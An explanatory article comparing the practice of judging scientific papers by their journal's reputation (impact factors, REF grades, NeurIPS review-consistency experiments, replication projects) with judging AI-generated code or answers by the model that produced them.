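# Judging AI outputs by the model that made them: lessons from judging papers by their journal

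## What it means to judge work by its source

Judging work by its source means estimating its quality from where it came from. Academics do this when they rate a scientific paper by the journal that published it. People who build or use AI do it when they rate a program, an answer or a batch of training examples by the model that produced it. Researchers have criticised and measured the academic habit for decades, but the AI habit is only a few years old and there is much less evidence about it.

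### A hiring committee and a software team

Academic economists give special weight to five journals: *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2018) describe hiring and promotion meetings where faculty count a candidate's articles in these "top five", including those still in the pipeline, and note how quickly the candidate produced them. They discount papers published elsewhere because they assume the top five rejected them first.

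Heckman, an editor of one of the top five economics journals, and Moktan traced the careers of economists whom the 35 leading US departments hired between 1996 and 2010. Candidates with one top-five article received tenure, a permanent post, at a rate 90% higher than candidates with a similar number of publications but none in the top five. With two such articles the rate was 260% higher, and with three it was 370% higher. Good economists presumably get more papers into good journals, so fair committees would also produce some of this gap. But top-five articles remained a strong predictor of tenure after Heckman and Moktan controlled for citations counted ten or more years after the decision. Committees gave the journal's name more weight than later citations justified, though they could not have known those citations at the time.

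Few evaluators judge research by its source alone. In 2022 the scientific publisher PLOS surveyed 485 biologists who had recently sat on hiring, promotion or grant committees. *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility* (Hrynaszkiewicz, Novich and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% normally use the reputation of the journal, its impact factor or the reputation of the author or laboratory to decide whether research is credible. Only 1–2% relied on such cues exclusively. The biologists were describing their own conduct, though, and probably knew which answer sounds better.

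In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes writing production software with Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's Claude models write and run code on the user's instructions. He no longer reads every line it writes. He expects it to get routine jobs right, such as a web endpoint that queries a database and returns the results, because it has done so repeatedly. He compares this with his time as an engineering manager, when he would use another team's image-resizing service and look at its code only if something seemed broken. But he is uncomfortable relying on Claude Code this way because, unlike a human team, it has no professional reputation to protect. He also suspects that every unchecked success raises the risk of trusting the tool at the wrong moment.

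Some companies go further and forbid people from reading the work. The software company StrongDM instructs its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) places this instruction at one end of an ongoing dispute, opposite developers who want a person accountable at every step.

Teams that train models face a similar choice over whole datasets. Much training data is now text written by another model, called the teacher model. According to Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, developers often pick the teacher with the highest test scores, and so use those scores to judge how useful its answers will be for training. Hu and colleagues found cases where this method picks the wrong teacher. Still, a strong teacher can be the better choice. In *Reducing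 the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a model learned far more from a strong teacher's examples than from a lightweight one's.

### Item, source and check

The **item** is the one paper or AI output being judged. Its **source** is the journal or conference that published the paper, or the model that generated the output. For AI, the source in the strict sense is the **source model**, which is a particular model in a particular version and setup. A product name can cover several source models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose developers used Claude Code while three new Claude models came out, so anybody there who trusted "Claude Code" was trusting a mixture of sources. The usage logs recorded who used the tool and how heavily, but not which model each developer was running.

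A source's **track record** is the recorded successes and failures of its earlier items. An **item-level check** is any examination of the item itself, such as reading it, running tests on it, repeating the experiment or having a judge score it. Checks range in depth from a glance at the figures to a full replication.

Waltman and Traag (2021) argue in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* that nobody can observe an article's value directly, and that its citation count and its journal's average are both observable stand-ins for it. A reviewer's verdict on a piece of code is also a stand-in. Choosing between judging work by its source and checking it therefore means choosing between two imperfect kinds of evidence, and a hasty check could well be the worse of the two.

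### The journal impact factor

The best-known summary of a journal's track record is the **journal impact factor**, the average number of citations in a given year to articles the journal published in the previous two years. Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher developed it to help select journals for the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which. Universities later began using it to judge researchers. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues) found that 40% of a sample of research-intensive universities in the United States and Canada mentioned the impact factor, or a closely related term, in their promotion documents.

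The data company Clarivate publishes the figures every year. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives this formula for 2025:

$$\text{impact factor} = \frac{\text{citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}{\text{number of articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024}}$$

Take an invented journal that published 100 articles over those two years, with the following citations in 2025.

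| Number of articles | Citations to each | Total citations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 15 | 4 | 60 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 45 | 135 |
| 1 | 180 | 180 |
| **100** | | **500** |

The impact factor is 500 ÷ 100 = 5.0. The median is 1, since the two middle articles have one citation each when all 100 are ranked by citations. Ninety articles fall below the journal's average. Four articles account for 315 of the 500 citations, and without the most cited one the impact factor would drop to 3.2. The numbers are made up, but this uneven distribution is normal for journals, and critics of the impact factor have relied heavily on it in their arguments.

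The formula's numerator counts citations to everything in the journal, including editorials and letters, but its denominator counts only articles and reviews. If the invented journal also ran editorials that drew 40 citations, its impact factor would rise to 5.4 without any change in the articles.

The spread from 0 to 180 citations inside the journal is **within-source variation**, the differences among items from the same source. **Between-source variation** is the difference between the averages of different sources, such as this journal and a rival with an impact factor of 2.5. A reader who knows only the journal's name can infer something about how its average compares with other journals' averages, but nothing about where a particular article falls in the spread. A user who knows only which model wrote an answer is in the same position, because a model's outputs also vary around an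 average.

### Where reputations come from

Journals usually put a paper through peer review before printing it. An editor sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, called referees, who advise the editor to accept it, ask for changes or turn it down. The editor then decides. The top five economics journals accepted 15% of submissions in 1980 and 6% in 2012, according to figures that Heckman and Moktan cite. A journal's name on a paper therefore partly reflects a check that other people have already made on that particular paper.

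An AI output usually arrives without any such history. The model's name is attached to everything it produces, so its reputation has to come from outputs other than the one being judged. To explain why people regarded Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as a step change in coding, He and colleagues cite the developer's own benchmark results, independent evaluations and reviews by practitioners. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A leaderboard ranks models, either by benchmark scores or by the votes of users who compare answers. Companies often consult these rankings when they need a model for a task.

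The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into a single score in the version described in *AI Model Evaluations*. Part of that score depends on an **LLM judge**, a large language model (LLM) that people use to score or compare texts. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that a language model marks the answers to HLE-Diamond, a test of 1,000 open-answer questions that makes up 10% of the index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly and the ranking stayed largely the same, which suggests that the ranking is less sensitive to the choice of grader than the exact scores are.

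### Why people take the shortcut

The most obvious reason to judge work by its source is the volume of work to check. At the company that He and colleagues studied, management set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

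Automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. An AI reviewer that examines the code is making an item-level check, whatever its quality, so this rise shouldn't be read as faith in the model. The growing number of approvals without comment looks more like trust in the source, though a silent approval may follow a careful reading. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects.

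Public projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) analyzed 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular code repositories and found no trace of human involvement in 84% of them. Maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment.

People also skip checks on work they distrust. ITPro reported on a survey by Sonar, a code review company with a stake in the subject, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they review it before committing it. Many of the others seem to doubt the code but lack the time to check it.

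Checking is slow in academia as well, and often beyond the evaluator's competence. Citations take years to accumulate, and a committee with a shortlist cannot wait for them. Reading the papers is quicker, but a committee may lack the expertise to judge work outside its own specialties. Only 20% of the biologists in the PLOS survey were very or extremely satisfied with their ability to spot signs of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Even Heckman and Moktan, who dislike the reliance on top-five journals, grant that the case for it is strong at some level, because economics has grown and become more specialised, and departments want some certificate of quality.

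The source, by contrast, is easy to look up. The journal's name is on the candidate's CV, and the software team usually chose the model. Some easily checked signs of quality in the work are also no longer reliable. Willison used to take a code repository with a hundred commits, a good introduction and automated tests as a sign that somebody had put care into it. He can now produce one in half an hour, and he can't tell it from a carefully made one by looking, even among his own projects. He now wants to know whether anyone has used the software.

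### Three questions about the shortcut

Judging work by its source saves effort, but its accuracy depends on how well the source predicts the quality of the item. For journals, the source seems to be some guide to quality, but not a strong one. In *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023) found correlations between journal impact and article quality of 0.11 to 0.43 across 27 broad fields. They took these as support for *The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment*, which opposes using journal metrics to judge single articles. For models, much depends on whether a high average across many tests carries over to the task at hand.

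Someone who knows an item's source may see more or less merit in it than the item alone would justify. The **label effect** is the change in a judgement caused only by showing the judge the source's name. Where this effect is large, a committee that adds up "good journal" and "the referee liked it" may be counting the journal twice. A team that lets an LLM judge see which model wrote an answer runs the same risk.

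A source's track record may predict quality less well once evaluators rely on it, because authors, editors and AI developers can see what evaluators reward and adjust to it. Heckman and Moktan report that many young economists consider a topic not worth pursuing if no paper on it could get into the top five journals. An AI developer who knows which tests feed a leaderboard can likewise work on those tests first.

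## How well a journal predicts the quality of one paper

### Citations inside one journal

In the 1990s the Norwegian biologist Per Seglen studied how citations were distributed among the articles in three biochemistry journals. The most cited 15% of articles received half of the citations, and the most cited half received about 90%. An article in the top half therefore had, on average, about nine times as many citations as one in the bottom half, although both were credited with the same impact factor. The distribution was less skewed than in the invented journal with an impact factor of 5.0, but it had the same general shape.

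Seglen concluded that evaluators should not use a journal's impact factor to judge an article or its author, and critics have repeated the argument since. Waltman and Traag reply that skewed citations do not by themselves show that the journal is a bad guide to the article. Citations are an awkward measure here because a prominent journal may bring its articles extra citations whatever their merit. It is more useful to compare the journal with the judgments of people who have read the papers.

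### Expert grades for 96,031 articles

The United Kingdom produces many such verdicts through its Research Excellence Framework (REF). Universities submit a selection of their researchers' work, panels of specialists grade each item, and public research funding depends on the grades. More than 1,000 specialists took part in the 2021 round, and at least two of them assessed each article before the panel for that subject confirmed a grade. The scale runs from 0 to 4*, and 4* means "world-leading in terms of originality, significance and rigour".

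Thelwall and colleagues matched the provisional grades to 96,031 journal articles published between 2014 and 2018. They dropped the few articles with a grade of 0, because that grade sometimes seemed to reflect a disqualified author rather than a bad paper.

Thelwall and colleagues calculated their own citation average for each journal instead of using the official impact factor. For every article in a journal, including those that nobody had submitted to the REF, they added one to the citation count, so that uncited articles could be included, and took the logarithm. They divided the result by the average for articles from the same field and year, and then averaged over the journal. The logarithm keeps one very highly cited article from greatly raising the journal's average, as the article with 180 citations did in the invented example. The division makes a mathematics journal comparable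 with a medical one. Thelwall and colleagues suspect that the commonly published journal metrics, which lack the logarithm, would track the grades less well.

In every broad field, articles in journals with higher citation averages tended to get higher grades. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. Among 94 narrower fields with at least 750 graded articles, the highest correlation was 0.54, for infectious diseases, and the only negative one was for a catch-all computer science category.

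Correlations tended to be higher in the health and life sciences and lower in the arts and humanities, but they varied widely within each group. Economics was near the top at 0.5, which is some support for economists' habit of looking at the journal first.

Even in medicine, the broad field where journals were most strongly related to article quality, the journals that published 4* articles overlapped heavily with those that published 3* and 2* articles. An article in a journal well above average had a reasonable chance of scoring 3*, and in nearly all fields it might also score 2*. Journals with low or moderate citation averages published 4* work in every field.

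Two mechanisms probably account for most of the differences between fields. The first is how well citations track the quality of a single article. They do so fairly well in some fields, because researchers there mostly cite work they are building on. In the humanities researchers often cite for other reasons, which also makes a journal's average citation count a weaker measure of quality. The second mechanism is how a field sorts its papers. If journals divide the work by topic, each one prints good and bad papers on its subject, and readers can infer little about a paper's quality from the journal's name. Journals come closer to forming a ranking by quality in fields where authors can choose among many general journals and try the most prestigious first.

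Thelwall and colleagues think the weaker correlations have no practical value for judging single articles. But they accept some use of journal citation rates for minor decisions in fields where the correlation is stronger, especially when nobody has the time or expertise to read the articles.

### What the correlations mean for two papers

A correlation of 0.43 is hard to picture. It helps to ask how often the journal would pick the winner. Take two papers from the same field at random, and bet that the one from the higher-impact journal is the better paper. If journal impact and quality both follow bell curves with correlation $r$ between them, the chance of winning is

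$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The formula comes from a geometrical argument. Let $D_J$ be the difference between the two papers' journals and $D_Q$ the difference between their qualities, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between these differences is again $r$, so

$$D_Q = r\,D_J + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;Z$$

where $Z$ stands for everything about quality that the journal does not capture, and is independent of $D_J$. Plot $D_J$ on one axis and $Z$ on the other. Every direction from the centre is equally likely. The bet wins when $D_J$ and $D_Q$ have the same sign, which happens in two opposite wedges of the plane, each with an angle of $\pi/2 + \arcsin(r)$. Dividing the two wedges by the full circle, $2\pi$, gives the formula. With $r = 0$ the journal does no better than a coin, and with $r = 1$ it always wins.

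Evaluators often compare journals that are further apart than two picked at random. The last column below therefore gives the chance when one paper comes from a journal one standard deviation above its field's average and the other from a journal one standard deviation below.

| Correlation | Where it occurs | Better paper is in the higher-impact journal, random pair | Same, journals far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
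| 0.11 | Weakest broad field | 53.5% | 56% |
| 0.43 | Strongest broad field | 64% | 75% |
| 0.54 | Strongest narrow field | 68% | 82% |

In the field where the journal predicts quality worst, choosing the paper from the higher-impact journal is barely better than flipping a coin, even when the two journals have very different standing. In the field where it predicts best, that choice is wrong about one time in three for random pairs and one time in four for pairs whose journals are further apart in standing. That is a lot of error for a decision about somebody's career, but it might be acceptable for deciding which of two papers to read first.

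These percentages are approximate for two reasons. First, the REF has only a few grades, so many pairs of articles tie, while the formula assumes that articles with the same grade still differ in quality. Pölönen, Guns and Engels, in *Journal metrics as predictors of Research Excellence Framework 2021 results*, put the shares at roughly 36% for 4*, 48% for 3* and 15% for 2*, so two random articles would share a grade nearly two times in five. Second, Thelwall and colleagues calculated rank correlations, while the formula strictly needs ordinary correlations, but for values this size the correction is less than one percentage point.

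### Why the true relation could be weaker or stronger

The assessors could see which journal had published each article. The REF's organisers repeatedly told them to ignore it, but some may have considered it anyway, and it may have influenced others without their noticing. If a panel gives an article a better grade because it appeared in a famous journal, the correlation rises even though the article is no better. Economics is a possible example. An earlier analysis of articles from 2008 found a correlation above 0.6 in economics, clearly higher than the later 0.5. One possible reason Thelwall and colleagues give is that economists may look up impact factors and care about them.

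Noise in the grades works the other way. Two careful specialists can disagree about the same article, and the final grade is partly a matter of who happened to read it. No journal metric could predict that part, so the noise pulls the measured correlation below the true one. The standard correction is

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}$$

where reliability is the share of the variation in grades that reflects real differences between articles. Suppose, for illustration, that it is one half. The correlation of 0.43 then becomes 0.61, and the chance of picking the better of two random papers goes from 64% to 71%. At the weak end, 0.11 becomes 0.16 and the chance goes from 53.5% to 55%. Noise can therefore hide a fairly useful signal in the best fields, but it can't turn a very weak signal into a good one.

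Selection probably also lowers the figures. Universities submitted what they considered their best work, an average of 2.5 items per researcher, so few of the weakest papers were included. A journal's name might be more useful for telling a sound article from a very poor one than for telling a 3* from a 4*.

It isn't clear which of these effects is largest. An experiment in which panels graded the same articles with the journal's name removed would help a lot. Until someone runs one at this scale, the best available estimate is the range from 0.11 to 0.43, though the true value could be lower or higher.

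### Ratings of journals by experts

In Finland, 23 panels of researchers sort journals and book publishers into four levels, from 0 to 3, and the government uses these levels to distribute part of its university funding. Pölönen and colleagues applied the Finnish levels to 154,826 articles that British universities had submitted to the REF and compared the levels with groupings based on the impact factor.

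The Finnish levels followed the REF grades much more closely. For 133 universities, scores calculated from the Finnish levels accounted for 80% of the variation in REF scores. A newer citation measure that adjusts for differences between fields accounted for 60%, and the impact factor accounted for less than that.

The gap also appears when university departments are grouped by the share of their outputs graded 4*. In departments where that share was below 20%, an average of 13% of articles had appeared in journals at the top Finnish level. In those where it was at least 60%, the average was 47%. The share of articles in the top quarter of journals by impact factor rose much less, from 37% to 52%.

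Part of this comes from how the categories were built. The top Finnish level contains only 745 journals, while the top quarter by impact factor has 3,320 and includes 60% of all the submitted articles, too many for it to separate them well. Pölönen and colleagues also suggest that researchers know things about journals that citation counts miss, such as how carefully the editors work. But the two sets of ratings may also agree because Finnish and British academics probably share many opinions about which journals are prestigious, and those opinions may have influenced the REF grades.

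The 80% applies to whole universities, where the luck of individual papers averages out over hundreds or thousands of articles. The relation was considerably weaker for single departments. Pölönen and colleagues expect it to be weaker still for individual articles, but they could not test this because the REF does not publish those grades. They advise against using any journal rating, including the Finnish one, to compare individual researchers.

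### Whether the findings hold up

Expert grades reward originality and significance as well as rigour. A reader who wants to rely on a result may care more about whether it is true. A famous journal may be a worse guide to truth than to expert grades, because such journals look for surprising findings, which are more likely to be wrong.

Biologists in the ReproSci project tested this idea on research into the immune system of the fruit fly *Drosophila*. They extracted 1,006 major claims from 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011 and checked each claim against later research. Later work had confirmed 61% of the claims, and nobody had followed up 24%. The project classed about 7% as "challenged", meaning that other published work or the project's own experiments contradicted them.

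In journals with an impact factor below 10, 5.8% of claims were challenged, compared with 7.8% in journals between 10 and 50 and 12.9% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Part of the gap could come from extra scrutiny, since other laboratories are more likely to build on a claim in *Nature* and discover that it fails. Nobody had followed up 29% of the claims in the lower-impact journals, compared with 18% in the three famous ones. But excluding these claims changes the comparison only a little, to about 8% versus 16%.

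The bigger problem is that the percentages imply only about eight challenged claims in the three famous journals. The project's statisticians adjusted for the authors' experience, their university's ranking, the year and other factors, and estimated that the odds of a challenge were 1.76 times as high in those journals as in the lower-impact ones, with a plausible range from 0.62 to 5.00. Claims in the three journals could therefore be somewhat less likely to be challenged than claims in the lower-impact ones, or much more likely. University ranking was more clearly linked to challenges. The odds of a challenge were nearly four times as high for claims from the world's top 50 universities as for claims from unranked institutions, many of them hospitals and research institutes.

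The project's biologists also tested 45 major claims that nobody had tested before, and 38 of them failed. They had picked 31 of the 45 because the claims looked suspicious, and all 31 failed. Of the other 14, which they picked because they were easy to test, seven failed. The second group is a fairer sample of untested claims, though 14 is very few and claims that are easy to test may not be typical. The 38 failures also make up more than half of all the challenged claims in the project, so the comparison between journals depends partly on which claims the biologists found suspicious.

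The US defence research agency DARPA funded a much larger project in the social sciences, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), which published several papers in *Nature* in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers in 54 journals, using new participants or independent data. The usual test of replication is a statistically significant result in the same direction, and 49% of the papers passed it. Other definitions of success gave rates between 29% and 75%. The median effect size, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

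All 54 journals were well known in their fields, and a finding published in one of them had roughly even odds of replicating. We can't tell from this result whether findings in more obscure journals would have replicated less often. Tyner and colleagues say that including less prominent journals might have raised or lowered the rate.

Another SCORE paper compares journals by their rules rather than their rank. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, took 600 papers from 62 journals and tried to get the same numbers by running the same analysis on the same data. This is a much easier test than replication, since a badly designed study can pass it. They could obtain the authors' data for only 24% of the papers.

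Some of the journals required authors to share their data, and a few also checked the analysis before publication. Of the papers that analysts could test, 65% to 72% reproduced exactly in journals with such rules, compared with 40% in journals without any. Miske and colleagues present this comparison as exploratory. The rules were common in economics and political science and rare elsewhere, so the difference may partly reflect the habits of those fields. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* covered only leading journals in those two fields, all of which require authors to share data and code, and found that more than 85% of claims were reproducible.

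A journal's name may thus be informative for reasons that have little to do with prestige. For example, readers who know that a journal requires authors to provide their data can better judge how easily others can check its papers, which they could not learn from an impact factor.

SCORE lacks a comparison by journal rank, but Dougherty and Horne (2022) provide one in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality in the behavioural and brain sciences*. Using about 45,000 articles and 190 replication attempts, they found that the impact factor was a weak and inconsistent predictor of accurate reporting of statistics, strong evidence in the data, and successful replication. A higher impact factor sometimes went with worse results. This fits the findings from SCORE, where hardly anything predicts these outcomes well. In *Assessments of Credibility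 in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, the median correlation between measures of repeatability and other possible signs of credibility was 0.08.

On this evidence, a journal's standing weakly predicts how experts will rate a paper, and may not predict whether its findings are true. The evidence that famous journals are worse is too weak to rely on.

### Two committees, one paper

A journal's name can only indicate a paper's quality if the editors and reviewers who accepted the paper could recognise quality. Machine learning conferences have tested this ability directly. Conferences in this field serve many of the purposes that journals serve elsewhere, and a paper at NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, counts for a lot on a CV.

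In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of the submissions to two committees, neither of which knew the other's decisions. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that went through the whole process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were accepted by both. With a different committee, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

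Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the data seven years later to find out why. They treated each reviewer's score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality of the paper} + \text{reviewer's general leniency} + \text{reviewer's personal view of this paper}$$

A review score combines a judgment that all the paper's reviewers share, the reviewer's leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion. Leniency is easy to correct for, because a harsh reviewer is harsh with everybody. After that correction, the shared judgment and the personal opinion each accounted for almost exactly half of the variation in scores. A personal opinion is not necessarily a mistake, since a reviewer may know the subject better than the others or put more weight on novelty.

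They also counted the papers' later citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to citations (correlation 0.05, standard error 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, papers with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at predicting which good ones would matter. If journals work similarly, a selective journal's name is better evidence that a paper isn't bad than that it is excellent.

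NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, after submissions had grown to more than 9,000. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. One committee rejected 51% of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted 15% of the papers that the other rejected.

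The 23% slightly overstates how inconsistent the process was, because many of the disputed papers were borderline. If a weak "accept" and a near-miss "reject" count as agreement, the figure drops to 16%. The organisers later showed the other committee's reviews to the senior reviewers who had handled the disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, these reviewers said that either decision would have been reasonable. In 45% they still agreed with their own committee, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

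People may be able to agree only so far on how good a paper is. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

Experiments like these take a lot of work, since hundreds of papers need a second set of reviewers. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026), an independent researcher, tried to get the same information from public records. These covered 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. Huang estimated how much of the variation in scores reflected the papers themselves and then simulated pairs of committees. The two committees in each pair disagreed on 20–25% of papers.

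The model probably underestimates disagreement at ICLR a little. Reviewers there see each other's opinions before they settle on a final score, and the model counts some of the resulting agreement as real agreement about quality. When Huang checked the model against the 2021 experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, it predicted disagreement on 22% of papers with four reviewers each, but the actual figure was 27%. The ICLR estimates still suggest that the NeurIPS results were not peculiar to one conference. Huang found no robust sign that decisions had become less stable over the nine years.

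All of this evidence comes from conferences, which have to decide on thousands of papers by a fixed date. A journal editor can ask for a revision or find another referee, which ought to remove some of the noise, but nobody has run an experiment of this size on journals.

### Why stricter selection can be more arbitrary

The 2021 experiment suggests that a journal or conference that accepts fewer papers is not necessarily a more dependable mark of quality. NeurIPS gives its most admired papers a talk or a "spotlight" in addition to a poster. If the conference had accepted only those papers, one committee would have taken 29 of the 882 and the other 25, and they would have agreed on three. The second committee would have rejected 89% of the first one's choices, compared with 97% if it had chosen at random.

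One reason is that the best papers are close in quality. Most reviewers can recognize the many submissions that are clearly too weak, but the few papers near the top differ less than reviewers' tastes do. To get past a very strict cut-off, a paper needs to be good and also needs to draw reviewers who happen to like it. The stricter the cut-off, the more of the accepted papers owe their place to luck with reviewers.

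We can calculate the size of this effect from the 2021 correlation between the two committees' average scores, which was 0.586. We assume that scores follow a bell curve and that each committee accepts the papers it scores highest. The table gives the results for four acceptance rates, including those of the top five economics journals in 1980 (15%) and 2012 (6%). "Quality" here means only the part of the score that both committees share, measured in standard deviations above the average submission.

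| Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that a second committee would reject | Average quality of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 49% | 1.0 |
| 15% | 56% | 1.2 |
| 6% | 68% | 1.5 |
| 3% | 74% | 1.7 |

The first row is very close to the NeurIPS result. The last row is well below the observed 89%, so the choice of talks and spotlights must have been noisier than it would have been if based on scores alone. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these choices also depend on what might interest a broad audience, which is more a matter of taste.

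The two right-hand columns rise together. A stricter journal publishes better papers on average, so its name is still evidence that a paper it accepted is good. But the line between the papers that got in and those that just missed becomes less reliable. With an acceptance rate of 6% and referees as noisy as those at NeurIPS, about two thirds of the accepted papers would lose their places if different referees judged the same submissions, replaced by others that did about as well.

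The hiring committees that Heckman and Moktan describe assume that a paper published outside the top five journals was probably rejected by them. Even where they are right, one rejection from a very selective journal is weak evidence that a paper is bad, because such a journal rejects most good papers too. Several rejections would be stronger evidence, but the committee sees only where the paper was published. More than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues.

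## When a source's average is better evidence than a check of the item

A journal's standing only weakly predicts how experts will grade a paper. But the experts' judgments are noisy too, so an evaluator who reads the paper and ignores the journal can judge the paper less accurately.

### The ecological fallacy

The most basic objection to judging a paper by its journal is that an average describes a group, not its members. The **ecological fallacy** is the mistake of inferring something about an individual from a fact about the group. Waltman and Traag quote Leydesdorff, Wouters and Bornmann, who point out that a child can be weak at maths in the best class of a school district. Similarly, a poor paper can appear in an excellent journal.

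Paulus, Cruz and Krach (2018) explain in *The Impact Factor Fallacy* that when citations are unevenly distributed, a paper from the journal with the higher impact factor isn't necessarily likely to have more citations. Suppose a journal has 100 articles and an impact factor of 5.0, but 75 of those articles have fewer than three citations each. In a rival journal, every article has exactly three citations, so its impact factor is only 3.0. If you pick one article at random from each journal, the rival's article will have more citations three times out of four.

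This is a good argument against using the impact factor to summarise a journal, but a weaker one against using any summary at all. The rival has a higher median, three citations to one, and also a higher logarithmic average, the measure Thelwall and colleagues used.

Waltman and Traag reject the broader objection. An article's own citation count, which critics of the impact factor often recommend instead, is also only a stand-in for the article's value, and it may be a worse one. The journal's average can be useful even if it is wrong about some articles, as long as it is wrong less often than the citation count.

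### Two hundred articles

Waltman and Traag illustrate this with a simple example. A field has 200 articles, 100 good and 100 poor. Journal A published 80 of the good articles and 20 of the poor ones, and journal B published the rest. Half of the articles are highly cited. An evaluator wants to find the good articles but can see only each article's journal and citations.

If the evaluator picks everything in journal A, 80 of the 100 choices are good. Picking the 100 highly cited articles instead could do better or worse, depending on how accurately citations track value. If 90% of good articles are highly cited and 90% of poor articles are not, 90 of the 100 choices are good, so citations are a better guide than the journal. But if both figures are 70%, only 70 of the choices are good, and the journal is the better guide.

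The evaluator also has to find out which journal is better, and the only evidence for that is the same unreliable citations. If citations are 90% accurate, journal A has 74 highly cited articles and journal B has 26. If they are 70% accurate, journal A has 62 and journal B has 38. Journal A is still clearly ahead, because errors about single articles partly cancel out across a hundred articles. An average built from citations can therefore be a better guide to an article than the article's own citations.

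An evaluator can also use both kinds of evidence. The counts in the example give the chance that an article is good given both its journal and its citations.

| Article | Chance it is good, citations 90% accurate | Chance it is good, citations 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Journal A, highly cited | 97% | 90% |
| Journal A, little cited | 31% | 63% |
| Journal B, highly cited | 69% | 37% |
| Journal B, little cited | 3% | 10% |

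When the journal and the citations disagree, the evaluator should follow whichever is more accurate. When they agree, the evaluator can be more confident than either would justify alone. For example, suppose the evaluator needs only 62 articles and citations are 70% accurate. The 62 highly cited articles in journal A include 56 good ones. A random 62 from journal A would include about 50 good ones, and a random 62 from all the highly cited articles would include about 43.

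### What skewed citations can and can't show

Seglen argued against the impact factor because the distribution of citations within a journal is skewed. Waltman and Traag give two possible explanations for that skew. One is that citations reflect value well and the journal publishes a few outstanding articles among many ordinary ones. If so, the journal's average is a poor guide to any single article.

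Seglen's data also fit the other explanation, that citations are a poor measure of value. Researchers tend to cite papers that others have already cited, so two equally good articles can have very different counts. The articles in a journal might then be similar in value, and the journal's average would describe their value fairly well even though it describes their individual citation counts badly.

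Articles in the same journal may be similar in quality because referees try to keep out anything below the journal's standard and authors usually aim for the most prestigious journal that will take their work. But referees make mistakes, large journals can hardly fill their pages with equally good articles, and even a modest journal in a small field has to print a mixture. Waltman and Traag think the balance between these factors varies by field and journal. Citations are also weaker evidence for new articles, which have had little time to collect them. Italy's national research evaluation therefore gave more weight to the impact factor for recent articles and to citations for older ones when the two conflicted.

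The REF grades suggest that most journals publish articles of quite mixed quality. Even in the broad field where journal impact and grades are most strongly related, the correlation is 0.43, so differences in journal impact account for only about 18% of the variation in grades (0.43 squared). Some of the rest is noise in the grading, but a lot of it is probably real variation between articles in similar journals.

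An article's citation count may be no better as evidence of its quality than its journal. Waltman and Traag cite an analysis of the 2014 REF in which two journal indicators and the articles' own citations, adjusted for field, correlated about equally well with the panels' assessments. This isn't a clean test, because the panels could have seen both the journal and the citations.

### A simulated field with twenty journals

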